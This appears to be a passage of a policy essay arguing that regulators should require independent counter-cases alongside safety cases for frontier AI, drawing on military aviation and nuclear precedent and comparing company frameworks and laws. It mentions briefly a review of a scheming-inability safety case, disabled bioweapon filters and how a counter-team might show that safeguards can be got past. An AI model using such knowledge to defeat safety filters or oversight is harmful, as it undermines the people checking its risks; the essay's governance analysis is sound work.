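The authority wants an argument that will "stand up to 'cross examination'", written by a team of experts that includes the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It does not tell anyone to argue that the aircraft is unsafe. Haddon-Cave cited Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, who warned that a safety case needs one person skilled at writing it and another skilled at challenging it. Kelly thought the challenger was too often missing.

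Safety cases still get some outside scrutiny. The regulator is separate from the people who prepare the argument, so that no part of the ministry both writes a safety case and declares it acceptable. Safety case reports need endorsement at four stages, from first concept to the aircraft's entry into service. The safety case should also include feedback from internal and external oversight, which the authority lists among the grounds for confidence in the case. An author might therefore be tempted to include the praise and play down the complaints.

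### Nuclear sites and autonomous products

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to identify where a safety case is strong and where it is optimistic or uncertain. Each licensed site must have a nuclear safety committee that includes someone independent of its operations. The regulator's inspectors assess important safety cases themselves and can withhold permission until the operator has answered their questions. Their review is demanding, but they aim for a balanced judgement.

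UL 4600, which covers self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes. For many of these, developers must either address the item in their safety case or explain why it does not apply. The lists serve as objections written in advance by outsiders, so a developer cannot ignore a problem just because nobody on the project thought of it. However, they cannot cover faults peculiar to one product. Once the product is in use, developers must also track measurements that could show that a claim in the safety case is false. An independent assessor checks the work but may belong to the developer's company.

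| Duty | British military equipment | British nuclear sites | Products under UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose contrary evidence | Contractors must be able to detect it, and their reports must lead to it | Operators should identify optimism and uncertainty | Developers must track signs that a claim is false |
| Answer known objections | Contractors must explain gaps in the evidence and respond to audit findings | Operators must satisfy the regulator's inspectors | Developers must deal with listed hazards and mistakes, or explain why they do not apply |
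| Submit to independent assessment | The contractor's auditor always; an outside auditor if the ministry appoints one | A safety committee and the regulator | An independent assessor, who may be internal |
| Commission a full opposing argument | No | No | No |

ISO/IEC 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases, sets out the parts a case must have, including claims, an argument, evidence and assumptions, but not how good they must be. A completely one-sided safety case could comply, and so could a counter-case. Goal Structuring Notation has symbols for counter-arguments, but they are optional.

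### What happened to "risk cases"

After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to emphasise that they are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". The government rejected four of his 84 recommendations, including this one.

*MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, which combines the government's 2009 response with a 2012 update, gives the official reasons for keeping the term "safety case". The government believed that "name changes will add confusion" and that it could achieve the same purpose without a new name. It added that people in defence and civilian industry used the term widely and understood it well.

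The worry about confusion was reasonable, because a company supplying both the air force and a nuclear plant would have needed two names for the same kind of document. But the government used "risk cases" in its responses to several other recommendations. The official list of rejected recommendations also omits the words "not assuming safety", which gave the main reason for the proposed change.

The government opened the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 as an independent regulator, and it began auditing how the services manage their safety cases. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own the cases, but the government gave them to "duty holders", people who are personally accountable for operating the aircraft safely. This arrangement is better for exposing safety cases to serious criticism, because a regulator that owned a case would have been judging its own argument.

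Other changes were less complete. Manufacturers still supply the initial safety case for a design, although Haddon-Cave had wanted the ministry or the armed services to write all of it. A panel that reviewed progress in 2012 found that front-line crews and maintenance staff were increasingly involved, but called this "still an evolving area". The panel did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter and more consistent.

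Haddon-Cave also wanted Defence Standard 00-056 to define a "risk case" as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to a level as low as reasonably practicable. The government accepted this for military aviation, apart from the name, and in 2012 the regulator expected the next edition of the standard to include the definition. But the 2023 edition still defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that something "is safe", in almost the same words as the 2007 edition.

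The new definition would have been more modest, since controlling a risk is not the same as making a system safe. But "confirmation" also implies a favourable result. Whoever wrote a risk case would still have tried to show that the risks were acceptable, and nobody would have had the job of arguing otherwise.

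## Requiring counter-cases for frontier AI

Haddon-Cave wanted the term "risk case" to replace "safety case". In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) used it instead for a counter-case, a second document in which outside experts set out the dangers of a system that its developers argue is safe. Other researchers have since made related proposals, but as of December 2026 none of the company frameworks, laws and bills compared below requires a counter-case.

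### Who has proposed what

Clymer and colleagues give the idea only a few paragraphs. Like Leveson and Haddon-Cave, they worry that developers leave important dangers out of their safety arguments and that evaluators don't notice the gaps. They want regulators to put advanced AI systems "on trial" by reviewing a risk case, written by third-party experts, alongside each safety case. Ideally, the two sides would exchange several rounds of replies and meet in person before the evaluators decided. Regulators could fund the work so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

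They model the meetings on the advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. Outside experts sit on these committees, members of the public can often take part, and most of the discussion goes on the public record before a formal vote. This is a good model for the hearing but not for the risk case, because no committee member has the job of building the best case against the drug.

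Clymer and colleagues don't explain what a risk case has to prove. They define a safety case as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period is below some limit, such as 0.1%. An opposing team could hardly ever prove that the true figure was 0.2%, but it could show that the developers' evidence doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%. Opposing teams would therefore probably use most risk cases to challenge the justification for the safety claim.

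*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a weaker requirement. External "safety-case red-teamers" would look for defeaters but would not have to build an argument from them, and an executive might read only the repaired safety case.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes that public disclosure focus on risk reports. Each AI company would publish all the significant evidence about its current and near-future risks, with the strongest arguments on both sides. The report would cover security incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write it. It would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk, so it could contain everything an opposing team needs to write a counter-case without including one itself. Clymer has since said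 that risk reports are the better approach for the near term, because safety cases take more work and would restrict companies more.

### Has the Ministry of Defence already rejected the idea?

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment prepared for governments, cited Clymer and colleagues' recommendation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the recommendation deserved more scrutiny. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Clymer and colleagues cover the subject in little detail.

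They are right about the history and the lack of detail, but we can learn little about counter-cases from the ministry's decision. The government rejected only a new name, and Haddon-Cave had not proposed that an opposing team write a second document.

A more important criticism from Feakins and colleagues is that AI safety cases in general concentrate on the moment of deployment. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, as well as to tests in which it didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers, by contrast, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because its developers could find nothing wrong with it.

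An opposing team that presents its counter-case just before deployment can show that the tests are poor, but by then the company has already chosen the training data and methods. If the team had started earlier, it might have persuaded the company to train the model differently.

### Company frameworks, laws and bills

Anthropic comes closest to promising a counter-case. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out its rules for catastrophic risks, commits the company to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk" and to share what it finds. But Anthropic's own experts do this work as part of the same report that explains why the company thinks the risks are justified, and two of its executives approve the result.

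Anthropic must obtain an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. It must also obtain one when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions themselves. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If Anthropic published a nearly complete report on such a model, it would not have to appoint a reviewer unless the Trust asked for a review. Outsiders could read the report but would have no right to question the staff.

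The review also comes late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, after the executives have approved it, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, customers may already be using the models. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

OpenAI keeps more discretion. Under its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI will work with third-party evaluators "when available and feasible" if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing. Its November 2026 agreements with embedded assessors add outside scrutiny but do not assign anyone to argue against a system. Google's 2026 framework requires a safety case only at its critical capability levels, and a governance function decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

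In its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks normally have independent evaluators test those models. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The list could give an opposing team a useful start, but the company writes it.

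California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes much the same approach.

Federal plans involve more outside scrutiny. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. He had already called in June for compulsory third-party tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated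 research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government agency would be able to block dangerous models.

According to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would have much of the access an opposing team needs, but their task would be different.

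| Framework, law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary, in force | Outside review in some circumstances |
| Google's framework | Voluntary, in force | Neither a counter-case nor outside review as a fixed condition of deployment |
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | Neither; outside evaluation is at the company's discretion |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Outside review, with exceptions |
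| California's SB 53 | Law | Neither; developers describe any use of third parties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Neither |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside review by auditors |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Outside review, with government power to stop risky work |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Outside review by government evaluators |

### The case for a requirement

Few companies will pay for the strongest argument against their own product unless they have to. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes this line and observes that a long document is not necessarily complete. Embedded evaluators can notice omissions, but an opposing team would also have to work out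 what the omitted material implies and argue for that conclusion.

Competition makes voluntary counter-cases less likely. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but gave up that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It explained that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company that waited three months for a counter-case would have a similar problem. A legal requirement would impose the same wait on all developers it covered, though it might not reach their foreign rivals.

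Requiring counter-cases could also help regulators that are short of staff. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the capacity to review safety cases among the main challenges for developers and governments. With a good counter-case, officials could begin with three or four serious disputes instead of searching hundreds of pages for weaknesses. But they would have to read a second document, and a long list of weak objections would make their work harder.

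No regulator has decided on a frontier AI system after hearing a full counter-case, so nobody knows how much one would improve the decision, which is a good reason to start with trials. Greenblatt suggests that companies first test his risk reports voluntarily, with the right to keep the auditors' work inside the company, and accept stricter terms later. The same approach would work for counter-cases.

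*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems on which experts lack a consensus from those where experts agree on what to do but companies fail to do it. A law can make companies fund criticism, but it can't settle how to write or judge a counter-case while experts are still working that out.

### Objections and replies

A counter-case costs money and delays decisions. The illustrative one earlier took 55 person-weeks and $540,000. If five developers each needed two a year, the ten counter-cases would cost $5.4 million and occupy about twelve people full time. The leading AI companies could easily afford that, but finding the people would be harder. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. A rule could begin by requiring counter-cases for one or two decisions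 a year while more teams gain experience.

The delay matters more to companies than the fee. The illustrative timetable is 14 weeks long, more than half the longest interval Anthropic allows between risk reports. A permanent team could save time by starting during training and rechecking only the claims that a new model affects. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that developers are under commercial pressure and will want quick reviews. The team should therefore also report early if the safety case has an obvious gap.

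Counter-cases also take up the attention of safety staff. The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements seemed to be "distorting our safety efforts". A counter-case could do the same if researchers spent months answering trivial objections. The rule should therefore limit the number of counter-claims and let the adjudicator dismiss any that would not change the decision.

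Another objection is that companies would commission token counter-cases. They could hire a friendly consultancy or have a language model quickly write a long document. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a survey in which some experts feared that safety cases would become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough outside evaluation, and counter-cases could easily become one too. If the adjudicator chooses the team and publishes what access the team had, the company has less control over the result. Regulators could also test candidate teams by giving them an old safety case with known flaws and seeing how many they find.

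The people who make the decision could be tested too. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-written documents can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain a safety case, reason from it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. For example, an executive might have to explain the best objection to the case without notes and predict what would happen if a monitoring system failed. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unclear whether an executive could pass just by memorising a good briefing.

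Critics might also fear that the team arguing against a system could block it forever, since a clever team can always think of something else that might go wrong. The team couldn't do this if an adjudicator made the final decision, limited the number of replies and was allowed to accept some remaining doubt. But if the law requires developers to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1%, and nobody knows how to measure it that precisely, an honest adjudicator might still have to refuse every advanced system.

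The standard of proof causes that difficulty, which would still exist without a counter-case but be easier to ignore. Lawmakers who find the result unacceptable can choose another standard. They might let an adjudicator weigh a system's benefits, or the risks from rival systems that will exist anyway. Anthropic's policy provides for both. An adjudicator who approves a system on such grounds should state in the written decision that the developers have not shown the risk to be low, and explain the reasons for approving it anyway.

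Some counter-cases would contain dangerous details. To prove that a model's safeguards against biological weapons are weak, for instance, a team might need to describe how to get past them. It could send the full account to the adjudicator and publish only the claim, the type of evidence and the outcome. It could also use what Clymer and colleagues call proxy tasks, such as basic questions about weapons development, which indicate dangerous ability without requiring anyone to build a weapon. The public would still have to take some findings on trust. To reduce this problem, Greenblatt suggests having outside reviewers announce whether a company's redactions removed important evidence of risk.

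The objection that companies would publish less, or stop looking for bad news, is harder to answer. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case based several criticisms on weaknesses the company had admitted. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict. The disclosure led to the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), which a company that had never checked its filters would have avoided.

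Lawyers may worry even more, because a counter-case could show after an accident that the company had been warned. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, however, that documenting risk management can make AI development safer and cheaper, and that openness can reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. This is plausible for a company that acted on its warnings, but a counter-case would be strong evidence against a company that ignored them, which might be a good reason to require one.

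Lawmakers could protect companies from liability for anything they disclose, but companies would then have less incentive to fix the problems. Amodei opposes weakening existing liability, in a passage quoted with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A better approach would be to apply the duty whether or not a company publishes its safety case, and to punish companies more severely for hiding evidence from the opposing team than for having unfavourable evidence. Regulators would still struggle to tell when a company had decided not to run a test.

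### Greenblatt's worry about safety researchers

Greenblatt's main complaint about safety cases is that writing one puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe", which could distort their judgement. He expects the distortion to be worse at a company that would probably go ahead even if it could not make a good case, because the researchers would feel pressure to make the company look good.

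Clymer, by contrast, says that thinking about safety cases improved his understanding of how to reduce AI risks, for example by making him consider faults too rare to appear in tests. Both effects could be real, since researchers might learn more about a system while becoming too confident that it is safe. Neither Greenblatt nor Clymer offers a measurement.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases. That may be true in principle, but Haddon-Cave found the same one-sidedness among experienced military contractors. Safety cases work only when their users resist the obvious temptation to argue one side, so the method still needs some protection against it.

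A counter-case gives the adjudicator that protection but does little for the researchers, who would still spend months arguing that the model is safe. They might become less critical of their own work if they assumed that finding faults was someone else's job, or begin to see unfavourable results as something an opponent could use against them. A company could reduce these effects by having its researchers alternate between the two sides from one model to the next.

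Researchers could test whether this works by randomly assigning safety staff to write a safety case, a counter-case or a balanced risk report about the same model, and then asking everyone to predict the results of tests that nobody had run yet. If Greenblatt is right, those who wrote safety cases would predict too few dangerous results. Those who wrote counter-cases might predict too many.

Greenblatt also doubts that a poor safety case would persuade anyone to stop. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects the argument that "the developers can't demonstrate safety" to have less influence than evidence of danger. If he is right, a counter-case that shows only that the safety case is unjustified will not stop a determined company unless a regulator can refuse permission, though one with evidence that the model is dangerous might persuade the company's own staff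 or customers.

Greenblatt's risk report and a counter-case could be used together. He would accept a safety case inside the report, along with criticism of it, and a separate team could write that criticism as a counter-case. This would be better than asking one team to argue both sides, since he admits that people writing a risk report could also face strong pressure to play down concerns.

### What a workable rule must settle

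If a law said only that "developers shall obtain a counter-case", a company could comply with a cheap document that nobody reads. The existing proposals and Anthropic's policy address some of the practical questions.

| Choice | Clymer and colleagues' risk case | Greenblatt's risk report | Anthropic's outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety case for deployment, including use inside the company | Possibly when AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or could do some entry-level technical jobs | A highly capable model and a heavily redacted report, or a request from the trust |
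| Author | Third-party experts | Ideally, outsiders embedded in the company | Anthropic writes the report and outsiders comment |
| Payer | Regulators could fund it | Not specified | Not specified |
| Access | Not specified | Ideally, the same as an employee | A report with minimal redactions, and some answers to questions |
| Deadline | Not specified | Not specified | Comments within 30 days |
| Publication | Public discussion, except for sensitive material | A public report, with outside checks on redactions | Public comments, without confidential information |
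| Duty to respond | Several rounds of replies | The company has a chance to reply | None specified |

The trigger for requiring a counter-case should be an event that outsiders can observe. A company may be the only one able to estimate how much AI has sped up its research. Computing power used in training is easier to check, but developers may find ways to train dangerous models with less of it. A rule could require a counter-case before a developer releases a model more capable than any it has released before, or lets one work inside the company with little supervision. The team writing the counter-case should start when training starts, so that it doesn't finish too late. A serious incident should also trigger a new counter-case, even if the company has no release planned.

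A team that the developer did not choose should write the counter-case. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a compromise for audits in which developers would choose some verifiers from a government-approved list and, in the final phase, the government would assign one for each area of risk. Greenblatt suggests that reviewers might promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. That would make them more independent, but might exclude many of the few people with the right experience. A one-year ban for most team members and a longer one for the leader might be more practical.

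The developer should pay for the counter-case through a levy that the regulator collects and distributes. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort on the risk case as on the safety case, but that standard is hard to apply because a safety case may draw on years of work by hundreds of employees. The opposing team doesn't have to repeat all of that work. The rule could set a minimum budget and let the adjudicator increase it if an important claim needs an expensive test.

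The rule should stop the developer from relying on evidence it withheld from the opposing team. If the developer had a good reason to withhold it, such as its customers' privacy, the adjudicator could appoint one person to examine the material and report back.

The rule needs to specify what happens if someone misses the deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law. Under the blueprint, a government evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator was late. This protects companies from slow officials, but it allows a system to be released before its evaluation is finished. It would be fairer to extend the deadline if the developer caused the delay. If the opposing team caused it, the adjudicator could decide without the counter-case, but the developer would still have to prove its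 own claims.

The adjudicator should publish both sides' conclusions and the decision, with as much of the evidence as is safe to release. ARI proposes confidential filings and an annual report that combines the results. The report might reveal problems common to the whole industry, but customers could not tell which models had them.

Finally, the developer should have to answer every counter-claim that the adjudicator considers important, and the adjudicator should explain in writing whether each answer was good enough. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking safety cases after deployment, and regulators to withdraw approval as soon as new evidence invalidates one. The opposing team should therefore be able to reopen a counter-claim if the developer's answer turns out to be wrong.
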